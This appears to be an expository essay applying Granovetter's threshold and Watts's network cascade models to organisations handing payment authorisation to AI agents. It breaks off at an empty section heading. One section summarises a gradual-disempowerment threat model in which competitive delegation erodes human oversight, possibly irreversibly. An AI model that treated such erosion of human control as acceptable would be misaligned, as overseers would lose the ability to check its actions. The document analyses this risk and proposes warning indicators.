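# Threshold and cascade models of delegation to AI: Granovetter, Watts and the search for warning signs

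## Delegation to AI as a choice that depends on others

Threshold models describe how a behaviour spreads through a group whose members watch one another. Each member adopts the behaviour once a certain number or share of the others, called that member's threshold, have done so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the classic version in 1978, and in 2002 Duncan Watts applied the idea to networks, where each member sees only a few neighbours. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) describes how social scientists have used such models to study riots, bank runs, new technologies and shifting norms.

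The same reasoning may apply to organisations now deciding whether to let AI systems act without a person checking each action. If each organisation's decision depends on what the others decide, the number that delegate could stay steady for years and then change very quickly.

### One hundred organisations and their payments

Delegation here means letting an AI system make a class of decisions without a person deciding or reviewing each one. In an illustration from the bank J.P. Morgan, an AI workflow at a manufacturer detects overnight that a supplier has changed its invoicing currency, calculates a $2.3 million foreign-exchange mismatch over the quarter, collects three quotes and queues a hedging trade. In the morning the treasurer reads a two-sentence summary and chooses between Approve, Override and Escalate. This falls just short of delegation because a person still decides. The company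 would be delegating if the software made such trades without the treasurer's review. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on clearing payments between AI agents, opens with an example of delegation in which a procurement agent reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and releases the money before anyone verifies the judgement.

Most firms fall between the two, delegating some decisions and keeping others. According to PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash*, companies typically confine treasury agents to short-term, low-risk instruments and may send larger moves to a person.

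Suppose that 100 organisations each decide whether to let an AI system approve the same class of payments without a person reviewing each one. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, divides a payment into intent (what the payer wants), authorisation (whether the payment may go ahead) and settlement (the money moves). The 100 organisations are deciding about authorisation. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, reports from the note that under current systems a payment order must trace back to an instruction that the account holder clearly authorised. An organisation that delegates changes this practice by replacing that instruction with a standing mandate.

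### Why one organisation's choice can depend on the others

An organisation might decide whether to delegate purely on its own figures, such as what reviewers cost, how often the software errs and how large a typical payment is. If all 100 did so, threshold models would not apply. A steady rise in delegation would not show whether organisations were influencing one another. If each had a 1 per cent chance of delegating every month, whatever the others did, about half would have delegated within six years. Several mechanisms could plausibly make one organisation's choice depend on the choices of others.

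Competition is the most obvious reason a firm's choice to delegate depends on what other firms do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against firms that cede control to AI systems. If ten of the 100 firms have closed their review departments and pay their suppliers the same day, the eleventh has a new reason to follow.

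Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models the competitive problem for individual users of AI as a game in which two players each choose between careful and delegative use. A player does best by delegating while the other is careful, and worst by being careful while the other delegates. Each would rather they both be careful than both delegate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and taken alone it yields no thresholds, since delegating is the better choice whatever the other player does and both should do it at once. A threshold appears in what Hila calls delegation lock-in, in which careful users switch because abstaining puts them at a disadvantage once the majority has opted in. The benefit of adopting then has two parts: the quality of the results relative to the effort, and a gain from doing as others do, which grows with their number. Past some level of adoption,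 quality falls because errors go undetected and people lose the skill to spot them, but the gain from conformity can still keep everyone delegating. Hila offers no data, and the argument depends on how large that gain is.

*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of tipping across disciplines, lists reputation, group identity and conformity among the reasons people look to others before deciding. For payments, the worry is partly about legal liability. In a scenario from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a bank's payments agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent settle a payment using only technical access credentials. The contracts and limits of authority are on paper and in separate systems that neither agent can read during the transaction, and neither company has a record linking the payment to the agent and its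 authority. If someone disputes the payment, nobody has clear evidence of who authorised it.

The first of the 100 to delegate would have to defend the arrangement to its auditors and insurers alone, while the sixtieth could point to fifty-nine others. It is unsettled whether common practice would protect the sixtieth, and Davidovic and Tourpe count liability among the open legal questions, but a finance director may act on the belief that it would long before a court rules. Norms can also hold delegation back. Hila expects that people who openly discuss what counts as acceptable use will tend to hold one another to checking, whereas people who only see others profiting will tend to copy them. One possible outcome is a lasting mixture in which a stubborn minority keeps checking.

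Common suppliers and standards matter because a payment involves both a payer and a recipient. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises three such standards: Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses a user's authorisation as a signed mandate, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises checkout by AI agents, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. Each standard becomes more useful to its users as more banks and merchants support it, so people who delegate later find much of the infrastructure already in place.

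Shared suppliers can also create a false appearance of influence. If one accounting-software firm switched on automatic approval for forty customers in the same week, forty organisations would delegate together without any of them having looked at another. (Davidovic and Tourpe warn of correlated behaviour too, but they mean the agents' behaviour once organisations are using them.)

Organisations may also learn from others' results. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) distinguishes firms that copy whatever is common among their peers from firms that copy the peers who outperform them. Suppose two organisations watch the same five peers, and each would delegate once half of the peers it counts had done so. Three of the five have delegated, and those three are doing badly. The organisation that copies what is common counts all five and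 delegates, while the one that copies success counts only the two that outperform it and waits, because neither has delegated.

Learning from others can also lead to mistakes. Harris and Topaz describe informational cascades, in which people copy earlier decisions against their own information because they assume those before them knew something. A small amount of public information can break these cascades. If the 100 delegated for this reason, one well-publicised fraud might send many back to human review. Organisations that delegated to match a competitor's costs would find it much harder to go back.

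### Why it matters

Kulveit and colleagues give the broadest reason to care about delegation to AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on workers, taxpayers and officials who can refuse an order. If AI systems replace those people, humans would lose much of the influence they now have without deliberately exercising it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as individuals and institutions follow their local incentives and each hand over a little more work. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction. They argue from incentives and historical parallels rather than measurements, and propose, among other things, tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending, looking for early-warning indicators and finding out where the tipping points lie. One critique,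 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a reasonable objection, because the competitive pressure on the 100 organisations would weaken if the software stopped becoming more reliable. But although the steps Kulveit and colleagues describe are gradual, in a threshold model many small, individually sensible steps can add up to an abrupt change in the total.

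### The terms, worked through the example

The *adoption share*, written r, is the fraction of the 100 organisations that has delegated at a given time. Each organisation's *threshold* is the number of others that must have delegated before it does. Suppose one organisation has a threshold of 0, four have a threshold of 1, five have a threshold of 5, and the remaining ninety have a threshold of 11. The organisation with threshold 0 delegates for its own reasons and is the *seed*, the person or small group that adopts first and may set off others. The four with threshold 1 then delegate, which brings the total to five, so the five with threshold 5 delegate too. The total is now ten, but the other ninety each need eleven, so the process stops at r = 0.10.

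A chain like this, in which each adoption can trigger further ones, is a *cascade*, though this one is short. Now suppose one of the ninety, perhaps under a new finance director, lowers its threshold from eleven to ten. It delegates, the count reaches eleven, and the other eighty-nine follow. The average threshold has fallen by only a hundredth, but r has risen from 0.10 to 1. *Tipping* is a large change in the adoption share caused by a small change in conditions or in the seed. I chose ninety identical thresholds to keep the arithmetic short, and we shouldn't expect to find them in practice. Granovetter's general point, that the spread of thresholds matters and the average can mislead, does not depend on them.

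Seeds need not be the organisations with low thresholds. Almirall and colleagues rightly keep the two separate, since a cautious company may delegate first because a vendor paid for a pilot, while an easily persuaded one may never have seen anyone delegate. The *network* describes which organisations see which others. A real company probably watches a few competitors, its bank and its largest customers rather than all 99 others. Connections can be too sparse for a cascade to spread, or so dense that one neighbour's choice has almost no effect.

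Researchers define cascades and tipping points in different ways. In their simulations, Almirall and colleagues count a run as a cascade only if at least half the firms end up adopting, the climb from 10 to 50 per cent takes no more than 45 periods, and adoption rises by at least two percentage points in some period. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of delegating every month, and a period were one month, adoption would ordinarily fail this test, which is meant to exclude such cases. Krueger and colleagues report two definitions of a tipping point, one that allows gradual change and one that requires self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. Persistence matters for delegation because an organisation that has dismissed its payment reviewers cannot quickly return to human review.

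A *precursor* is a measurable change that comes before a cascade and could serve as a warning. In the example, r would have been a poor precursor because it stayed at 0.10 until the jump. A survey asking the ninety what they were waiting for might have given a better warning, if they knew and answered honestly.

### Three questions inside "can we see it coming?"

People who ask whether a cascade is foreseeable may want to know whether the population has become susceptible, which event will start the cascade, or how far it will spread. Some of these may be foreseeable when others are not.

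Susceptibility is a property of the population before anything happens. With ten delegators and ninety organisations one short of their thresholds, the example is as susceptible as it could be. Harris and Topaz, who study harmful conduct inside institutions, give an exact test for a model of this type. For each member, the test adds up the strongest influences that any k others could exert on it. Some group of k or fewer can start a cascade if and only if this sum reaches the remaining threshold of at least one member. In the example, a single additional delegator is enough. The test requires no forecast of who will move first, but it requires everyone's threshold and the strength of every influence, which would be very hard to get for real organisations.

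Even an observer who knew all 100 thresholds could not predict what would trigger a cascade or when. Any of the ninety could start it, and the cause might be a new finance director, a vendor's discount or a botched manual review. A susceptible population can go undisturbed for years, during which a correct judgement of susceptibility looks like a false alarm.

How far the cascade runs depends on the higher thresholds, which don't affect how it starts. If forty of the ninety have a threshold of 11 and the other fifty have a threshold of 60, the population still stalls at ten and a cascade is just as easy to set off, but it ends at fifty. Someone watching only the first ten adoptions could not tell the two cases apart.

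A regulator might need to know only about susceptibility, since that would be enough to justify requiring human review of large payments. A company planning its own controls would probably care more about the cascade's eventual size.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can show what must follow if organisations have thresholds of a given kind, including whether a warning is possible in principle, but it can't show that organisations have such thresholds. Simulation lets researchers drop simplifying assumptions one at a time and see which results still hold. Almirall and colleagues call their model explanatory and decline to use it to forecast any industry.

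Controlled experiments can show causation because the researcher decides who sees whom and how many people adopt at the start. Krueger and colleagues cite laboratory work in which a committed group overturned an established convention. The size of the group needed depended on features such as the network. But the subjects of these experiments are individuals with little at stake, whereas a company's payment controls pass through auditors and a board.

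Field records capture decisions with real stakes, but researchers have little control over the conditions. Adoption may rise because adopters influence one another, share a supplier or respond to a fall in price. Krueger and colleagues point out that a threshold that is sharp in a model may be hard to see in noisy data. Field records also over-represent cascades that happened, so a fair test of a warning sign must include cases in which the same sign appeared and no cascade followed.

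Evidence on AI delegation itself is the most relevant and the newest. The models assume that organisations respond to one another when deciding whether to hand over payments or other tasks, and this evidence has to establish whether they do.

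## Granovetter's theory of threshold distributions

In the example of the 100 organisations, lowering one threshold turned a stalled cascade into a complete one. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave a general method for working out such results from a list of thresholds. His main example was a crowd deciding whether to riot, but he meant the method to apply to any choice between two options whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each, such as striking, voting, migrating or adopting an innovation.

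In Granovetter's account, a person's threshold is the level of participation at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. A rioter, for example, runs less risk of arrest in a large crowd than in a small one. An organisation with expensive reviewers and relaxed auditors would have a low threshold for delegating payments to AI, while a closely supervised bank would have a high one. Two organisations may have the same threshold for different reasons.

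Granovetter took the idea from Thomas Schelling, whose models of residential segregation in the early 1970s gave each household a threshold for leaving its neighbourhood. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this literature, Schelling solved for the states in which nobody would want to change, and mainly found that there can be several. Granovetter asked which of these states a group reaches when it starts with nobody taking part, and found that the outcome can change sharply when the mix of thresholds shifts slightly.

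### From thresholds to an adoption share

Suppose the 100 organisations reconsider their policy in rounds, and each looks at the share that had delegated by the end of the previous round. Write r(t) for the share after t rounds. By the definition of a threshold, the organisations that delegate in the next round are exactly those whose threshold is r(t) or less. F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or less, so

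r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

This is Granovetter's difference equation, which gives each value from the one before. Starting from r(0) = 0, the first round brings in F(0), the share of organisations that will delegate even if no others do. In the earlier example, F(0) is 1 per cent, F(1%) is 5 per cent, F(5%) is 10 per cent and F(10%) is also 10 per cent, so the process stops. When one organisation lowers its threshold to 10 per cent, F(10%) becomes 11 per cent and F(11%) is 100 per cent, so every organisation delegates.

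If the share starts at zero, it can never fall. Any organisation with a threshold of 5 per cent or less also has a threshold of 10 per cent or less, so F never decreases as x rises, and a rise in one round cannot lead to a drop in the next. The share also cannot jump over an equilibrium. If F(r\*) = r\* and r(t) is below r\*, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)) is at most F(r\*) = r\*. The process therefore ends at the lowest equilibrium, even if there are higher ones.

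The same reasoning works on a graph with thresholds on the horizontal axis, F(x) as a rising curve, and a 45-degree line that meets the curve wherever F(x) = x. A vertical line from r(t) on the horizontal axis meets the curve at height r(t+1). A horizontal line from that point meets the 45-degree line at horizontal position r(t+1), and a vertical line from there meets the curve at height r(t+2). Repeating these steps traces a staircase that climbs between the curve and the 45-degree line and ends where the curve first crosses that line from above.

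A point where the curve crosses from below is also an equilibrium, but the group will not stay there. Slightly above it, F(r) exceeds r and the share keeps rising, while slightly below it the share falls back. In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore call crossings from above stable and all others unstable. An unstable crossing marks how far something would have to push the group before the share kept rising by itself.

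The slope of F at an equilibrium determines the total number of delegators added when one more person starts delegating. If the slope is 0.5, that person brings in 0.5 others on average, they bring in another 0.25, and so on, for a total of two including the first. With a slope of 0.9 the total is ten. The total grows without limit as the slope approaches 1, which makes it a natural candidate for a warning sign.

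### One missing threshold

Granovetter's simplest example gives the 100 organisations the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one each. The organisation with threshold 0 delegates, which is enough for the one with threshold 1, and those two are enough for the one with threshold 2. After 100 rounds all 100 have delegated. If another organisation with threshold 2 replaces the one with threshold 1, the first organisation still delegates, but nobody follows because the lowest threshold among the others is now 2. Adoption ends at one organisation instead of 100, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

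On the graph, the original curve stays one organisation above the 45-degree line all the way up, with F(0) at 1 per cent, F(1%) at 2 per cent, F(2%) at 3 per cent and so on. In the altered group F(1%) is 1 per cent, so the curve meets the line there and delegation stops at one organisation. If the missing threshold had been 80 instead of 1, eighty organisations would have delegated.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) generalize this requirement in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A cascade reaches all N members of a group only if, for every whole number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L members have thresholds of L or less. Otherwise, it stops at the smallest L for which this condition fails. When they removed one threshold at random from the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, the outcomes spread evenly across the whole range, so knowing that one threshold was missing gave almost no idea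 of where the cascade would stop.

Delegation can therefore fail to spread even when thresholds are low. If each of a hundred organisations would delegate as soon as one other did, but none would go first, none will delegate. Their average threshold is 1, far below the 49.5 of the group in which everyone delegates. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, makes the same point about large groups, which need enough willing members at every intermediate stage.

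### Normal thresholds and the critical spread

No real industry has exactly one organisation at each threshold, and an unbroken sequence seems contrived to produce a cascade. Granovetter therefore also tried the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve he thought typical of groups in which nothing strongly distorts how preferences usually vary around an average. He set the average threshold at 25 per cent and varied only the standard deviation, a measure of spread (about two-thirds of a normal population lies within one standard deviation of the average). Thresholds below zero count as zero, and organisations with thresholds above 100 per cent never delegate.

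As the standard deviation grows, equilibrium adoption rises gradually to about six of the 100, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Beyond that it declines slowly towards 50, because a wider spread puts more thresholds above 100. At a standard deviation of 50, for instance, the equation gives an equilibrium of about 90.

The jump occurs because two equilibria merge and disappear as the spread widens. When the spread is small, F meets the 45-degree line at a low share, a middling one and one near 100 per cent. A group starting from zero stops at the low crossing. Widening the spread lifts the lower part of the curve, which moves the low and middle crossings towards each other until they merge. When they merge, F touches the line with a slope of 1. Any further widening lifts the curve clear of the line at that point, and a group starting from zero then goes on to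 the only remaining equilibrium, near 100 per cent.

These two conditions are enough to calculate the critical point. Let r = 0.25 + σz, where σ is the standard deviation and z is the number of standard deviations by which r differs from the average. For a normal distribution, F(r) is Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve lying below z, and the slope of F is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of that bell curve. Setting this slope equal to 1, the slope of the line, gives σ = φ(z). Substituting this into F(r) = r gives Φ(z) = 0.25 + zφ(z), whose solution is z = −1.538. The critical standard deviation is then 12.22 percentage points, and the curve touches the line at an adoption share of 6.2 per cent.

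Granovetter thought this mathematical account had no sociological counterpart, since nothing obvious about a crowd explains why such a small change should have such a large effect. The share of organisations with low thresholds offers a partial explanation. With a standard deviation of 11, about 3.5 per cent of organisations have a threshold of 5 per cent or less, too few to carry adoption past 5 per cent. With a standard deviation of 13, the figure is 6.2 per cent, which is enough. A wider spread also produces more organisations with high thresholds, but those thresholds matter only after the rest have delegated, and by then adoption has passed most of them.

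Applying the equation round by round from zero shows the two sides of the critical point.

| Round | Adoption share, standard deviation 11 (%) | Adoption share, standard deviation 13 (%) | Rise in the round, standard deviation 13 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
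| 7 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 93.7 | 48.8 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 6.3 |

With a standard deviation of 11, the share settles near 1.7 per cent. With 13 it keeps rising, but growth slows over the first four rounds because the steps of the staircase are shortest where the curve and the line are closest, at a share of about 5.5 per cent. An observer who saw only rounds 1 to 4 would probably conclude that delegation was levelling off, but seven rounds later 94 per cent would have delegated. The nearer the standard deviation is to 12.22, the longer this slow stretch lasts.

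Krueger and colleagues associate normal thresholds with an S-shaped adoption curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The path for a standard deviation of 13 follows this pattern only after round 4, and the path for 11 never does. A round also has no fixed duration. The slow stretch lasts for years if organisations review their controls annually, but it could be over within a week if they watch one another daily.

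The stalled group also has an equilibrium near 100 per cent. At a standard deviation of 11, the unstable equilibrium is at a share of about 12 per cent. If a temporary subsidy raised delegation above that share, in the model it would keep spreading to nearly everyone. If the subsidy raised it only to 10 per cent, delegation would fall back, provided the subsidised organisations were free to stop.

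### How precisely the distribution must be known

Near the critical point, very small errors in the average or standard deviation matter. With an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the equation gives an equilibrium of 5.5 per cent. Either raising the standard deviation to 12.3 or lowering the average to 24.9 is enough on its own to give nearly 100 per cent. The average therefore affects the outcome, but Granovetter claims that it doesn't settle it alone.

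Suppose a regulator surveys 400 organisations, chosen at random from a large population with normally distributed thresholds, and all report their thresholds accurately. The survey would estimate the standard deviation with a standard error of about 0.43 points. An estimate of 12.2 would be compatible with a true value of 11.8, where adoption stops near 3 per cent, or of 12.6, where it reaches nearly everyone. Real answers would be less accurate, since few finance directors know how many competitors would have to adopt before they did. Wiedermann and colleagues regard individual thresholds as difficult, if not impossible, to quantify without prior knowledge of people's characteristics and social ties, and add that researchers also struggle to justify any particular shape for the distribution.

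Far from the critical point, thresholds don't need to be measured very precisely. If the average threshold is 25, delegation stays close to zero when the standard deviation is 8 and comes close to 100 per cent when it is 20. An error of one point in either standard deviation changes almost nothing. A rough survey could be quite useful if it showed that a population was well away from the critical point, though the surveyor could not know this without some idea of the distribution's shape.

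The jump also occurs with distributions other than the bell curve. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) uses the Beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 100 per cent, and varies the size of the seed instead of the spread. For a symmetric hump centred on 50 per cent, the critical seed is one-ninth of the population, and the final share there jumps by 75 percentage points. The jump again happens because the curve touches the line, this time at a share of 25 per cent, and the only other equilibrium is full adoption. Raising a permanent seed from 10 to 12 per cent would raise the final share delegating from about 17 to 100 per cent.

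### Crowds drawn at random

Even perfect knowledge of the thresholds in a large population is not enough to predict what a small group drawn from it will do. Granovetter imagined a city in which 1 per cent of people have a threshold of 0 per cent, 1 per cent have a threshold of 1 per cent, and so on up to 99, and in which crowds of 100 gather at random. The same arithmetic applies to industries of 100 organisations drawn at random from a large economy. The chance that an industry contains no organisation with a threshold of zero is 0.99 to the power of 100, or .37, in which case nobody delegates. The chance that it contains exactly one such organisation and none with a threshold of 1 per cent is .14, in which case only that one delegates. So in just over half of these industries at most one organisation delegates, whereas all 100 would delegate in an industry whose thresholds exactly matched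 the economy's.

The chance of that full result is about 2.7 per cent, from a formula for parking functions that Fontanari applies to thresholds. In the parking problem, n drivers enter a one-way street with n spaces, and each heads for a favourite space, taking the next free one if it is occupied. They all find a place only if, at every point along the street, enough drivers prefer the spaces up to that point, which is the same condition as for an unbroken cascade. The probability is (n+1)^(n−1)/n^n, where n is 100 in this case.

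Guaranteeing a seed does not make a large cascade likely. Fontanari's earlier paper, *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026), gives the probability of every possible cascade size when one member is certain to act and the others have random thresholds. If those thresholds are evenly spread, the chance that all N members adopt is 1/N, or 1 per cent for a group of 100. (This is below 2.7 per cent because his version allows thresholds of 100, and a single member with that threshold rules out full adoption.) On average about 12 of the 100 adopt, but in 37 per cent of groups the seed is the only adopter. The average share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of N, so a group of 10,000 would average a little over 1 per cent.

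This happens because an evenly spread population is a boundary case. In a very large one, F(x) = x, so every share is an equilibrium. Fontanari varies the distribution by setting F(x) = x^α. With α below 1, there are more low thresholds and a single seed sets off everyone, while with α above 1, there are fewer and the cascade dies out. The range of α over which the result is uncertain is one-tenth as wide in a group a hundred times larger. The chance mix of thresholds should therefore matter more for 100 organisations than for a whole economy, unless the economy itself is near the boundary.

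Macy and Evtushenko randomly drew thresholds for 100 groups of 100 members from the normal distribution at Granovetter's critical point, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. A quarter of the groups reached almost full participation and the others did not. Groups of 1,000 were no easier to predict. These results assume that members act exactly when their threshold is met, and Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individual behaviour changes the results considerably.

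The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that the number and severity of disorders in American cities in the 1960s were associated mainly with the absolute size of a city's Black population, and hardly at all with other local conditions. Granovetter argued that cities could have different outcomes even if their inhabitants had the same thresholds. If every incident has a 10 per cent chance of growing into a large riot, a city with one incident has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten has only a 35 per cent chance. Delegation could work similarly. If one industry runs a single pilot of automatic payments and another runs ten separate ones, the second is more likely to see a cascade, and a consultant comparing the two afterwards might wrongly attribute the difference to culture or software.

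### Why outcomes do not reveal preferences

Granovetter's two crowds differ by only one person in a hundred, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker break a window. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If all 100 organisations delegate to AI, it doesn't follow that most were keen to, and if only one does, the others may have been waiting for a second to do so.

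Statistical studies that relate behaviour to background characteristics have the same problem. Size, sector and regulation presumably influence an organisation's threshold, so they should correlate somewhat with delegation. But a regression on these characteristics will predict almost the same level of delegation for two almost identical industries, and near the critical point it may be wrong about one of them by 90 percentage points or more.

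Thresholds also don't show whether people are happy with the result. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right or particularly want to do it. Each joined in because he would have lost status by refusing once others had begun. Someone who knew only that the boys had low thresholds for stealing could not tell that most of them disliked the outcome. Something like this may happen with delegation, since Hila's careful users also switch to avoid a disadvantage. A company that abolishes its payment reviewers after twenty competitors have done so shows that it prefers delegating to being left behind, but it might still have preferred an industry in which everyone kept their reviewers.

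Game theory assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices, which shows who gains and loses but becomes unmanageable with many different players. Granovetter replaced these payoffs with one number for each person, a threshold. This let him model 100 people who differ and who decide one after another, but thresholds alone are not enough to tell good equilibria from bad ones.

### What the model assumes

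The model requires a choice between two options. It can handle firms that delegate only some decisions if each class of decisions has its own thresholds, so that payments under $1,000 and payments over $1 million would have different curves. Counting a firm that has automated only small payments as a full adopter would make its competitors' thresholds look lower than they are.

Each member's net benefit must also change from negative to positive only once as adoption grows. Granovetter's counterexample is a visitor to an unfamiliar town who avoids a restaurant when it is almost empty and again when it is so full that the wait is unbearable. An organisation might delegate when half its competitors have done so and return to human review when 90 per cent have, perhaps because careful checking has become a selling point. With enough members like this, participation could swing up and down without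 settling.

The basic equation assumes that every member sees all the others and counts them equally. Granovetter relaxed this by giving friends more weight than strangers. For example, an organisation with a threshold of 50 per cent would not delegate when 48 of 100 have done so. But if it counts 20 close business partners twice, and 15 of those have delegated, it in effect counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and delegates too. In computer simulations with friendships of this kind, the group with the missing threshold rarely went beyond five to ten adopters. The group with an unbroken sequence of thresholds from 0 to 99 was much more easily disrupted, and for most of the combinations he tested, the most common result was a single adopter.

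Members must also judge correctly how many others have acted. A uniform error across the group does no harm, and Granovetter thought that errors which vary systematically with people's thresholds were easy to allow for. Concealment is more troublesome. If organisations hide that they have delegated, because being one of a few would look reckless, many thresholds may have been met without anyone knowing. Publishing the true figure could then set off a cascade by itself, which is awkward for any regulator that wants to monitor delegation openly.

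The model holds thresholds fixed while the cascade runs, though Granovetter did not think of them as permanent traits. A person's riot threshold applies to one particular situation, and the arrival of the police may change it. He assumed only that thresholds often last long enough for the group to reach equilibrium. This is a strong assumption for AI software, which changes in price and reliability, but the equation can still be useful if thresholds move slowly. The group that stalled at 1.7 per cent had an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 11. If cheaper software gradually lowered every threshold by the same amount, the equilibrium would rise slowly to about 5.4 per cent as the average fell to 23.1, and a further small reduction would lead nearly everyone to delegate.

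The basic model assumes that nobody who adopts ever stops. This makes no difference when adoption starts from zero, because the share only rises and no adopter has a reason to withdraw. It matters if thresholds later rise. Suppose the standard deviation of thresholds widened from 11 to 13, everyone delegated, and the standard deviation then returned to 11. Even if organisations were free to go back to human review, none would, because the equilibrium near 100 per cent still exists at 11. Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter and Roland Soong dropped the no-reversal assumption in 1983.

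Wiedermann and colleagues object to the results themselves. With bell-shaped thresholds and few seeds, the model usually predicts that either almost nobody or almost everybody will act, which they consider unrealistic, since some people will never join in however many others have. Their remedy divides the group into those certain to act, those who might act, and those who never will. Writing R(t) for the number acting, A for the number certain to act and C for the number who might, the equation becomes

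R(t+1) = A + C × F(R(t)).

Suppose 45 of the 100 organisations would never delegate, five would delegate whatever the others did, and the other fifty have normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 11. Delegation then settles at about eight organisations. If five of those fifty also become certain to delegate, it settles at about 55. The small change still causes a large jump, but only to a little over half of the organisations, which seems more plausible for payments than all 100 delegating.

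### When thresholds explain nothing

Granovetter also described when his model would be of little interest. In an example he borrowed from Max Weber, people on a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They are responding to the weather, not to one another. The accounting-software firm's forty customers are in the same position. In such cases all or most thresholds are 0 or 100 per cent, meaning that people act or refuse regardless of what others do, and Granovetter regarded the model as in effect falsified.

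This conclusion can fail even if the influence of others is weak. Someone in an expensive suit has good private reasons to open an umbrella early, and those reasons lower that person's threshold. The outcome depends on how many members have thresholds between those of the certain and impossible adopters, and on how closely bunched those thresholds are. In the equation with certain, possible and impossible adopters, a sudden jump requires the slope of the whole right-hand side to exceed 1 somewhere. If the possible adopters have normally distributed thresholds with a standard deviation of 11, they must make up more than about 28 per cent of the population. With a standard deviation of 20, they must make up about half. Below those shares delegation could still grow, but small changes would have only limited effects.

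The criterion is hard to test. Granovetter suggested reading a person's threshold from the number who had adopted before them, but admitted that this procedure is tautological. A doctoral student, David Dozier, applied it to records of family planning in Korean villages, where it could make predictions for villages left out of the calculation. If 100 organisations delegated one after another for entirely private reasons, the procedure would assign them thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the same sequence that produces a perfect cascade. The order of adoption therefore cannot show that anyone was influenced. To show influence, a researcher needs to know what an organisation would have done if fewer others had gone first.

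## Watts's theory of cascades on networks

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, replaced Granovetter's assumption that everyone sees everyone else with a network in which each member of a large population observes only a few others. He wanted to explain why a very small shock occasionally sets off a very large cascade when most shocks of the same size have almost no effect. His examples included books that become hits on small marketing budgets and the power failure that spread across the western United States in August 1996.

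### The model

Suppose there are n organisations, with links between randomly chosen pairs. Linked organisations are neighbours and observe each other. An organisation's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has. The share of organisations with degree k is p_k, and the mean degree is z. Watts assumed that z is tiny compared with n, since building relationships and gathering information both cost money.

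Each organisation has a threshold φ, which in this model is a fraction of its neighbours rather than of the whole population. With a threshold of 0.18, an organisation that observes five others delegates as soon as one of them has, since one in five is 20 per cent. An organisation that observes ten needs two delegating neighbours, and one that observes twenty needs four. Watts thought it natural to use fractions for decisions, because a single signal matters less to someone who receives many.

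At the start nobody delegates. One organisation, the seed, is then picked at random and delegates regardless of its threshold. The others reconsider one at a time in random order, and those that delegate never go back. A new delegator can only bring others closer to their thresholds, so the order affects how long the process takes but not which organisations end up delegating. The network, the thresholds and the seed therefore determine the final adoption share, and any difficulty in predicting it comes from not knowing them fully.

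### Vulnerable nodes

In a large, sparse random network, two neighbours of the same organisation are very unlikely to be linked to each other. Early in a cascade, then, nobody has more than one delegating neighbour. An organisation with k neighbours, one of which has delegated, follows only if its threshold φ is at most 1/k, or equivalently if k is at most 1/φ. Watts called such nodes vulnerable and the rest stable. An organisation can be vulnerable because its threshold is low or because it observes so few others that one of them is a large share.

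If all the seed's neighbours are stable, the cascade stops. If one is vulnerable, it delegates and exposes its own neighbours, each of which again has one delegating neighbour. The cascade moves from one vulnerable node to the next until it can reach no more. In a very large network, it can therefore reach a sizeable fraction of the population only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster containing a sizeable fraction of the population. Having many vulnerable nodes is not enough if stable ones separate them.

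Watts put this forward as a conjecture. Lelarge (2010), in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, proved it for a broad class of random networks in which everyone has the same threshold. He called the members of the largest vulnerable cluster pivotal players, because switching any one of them eventually switches them all. His proof also relaxes the assumption that nobody switches back. If everyone can reverse, a lone seed might cancel its pilot before anyone follows. But if two neighbouring pivotal players delegate together, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the whole cluster still follows.

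### The cascade condition

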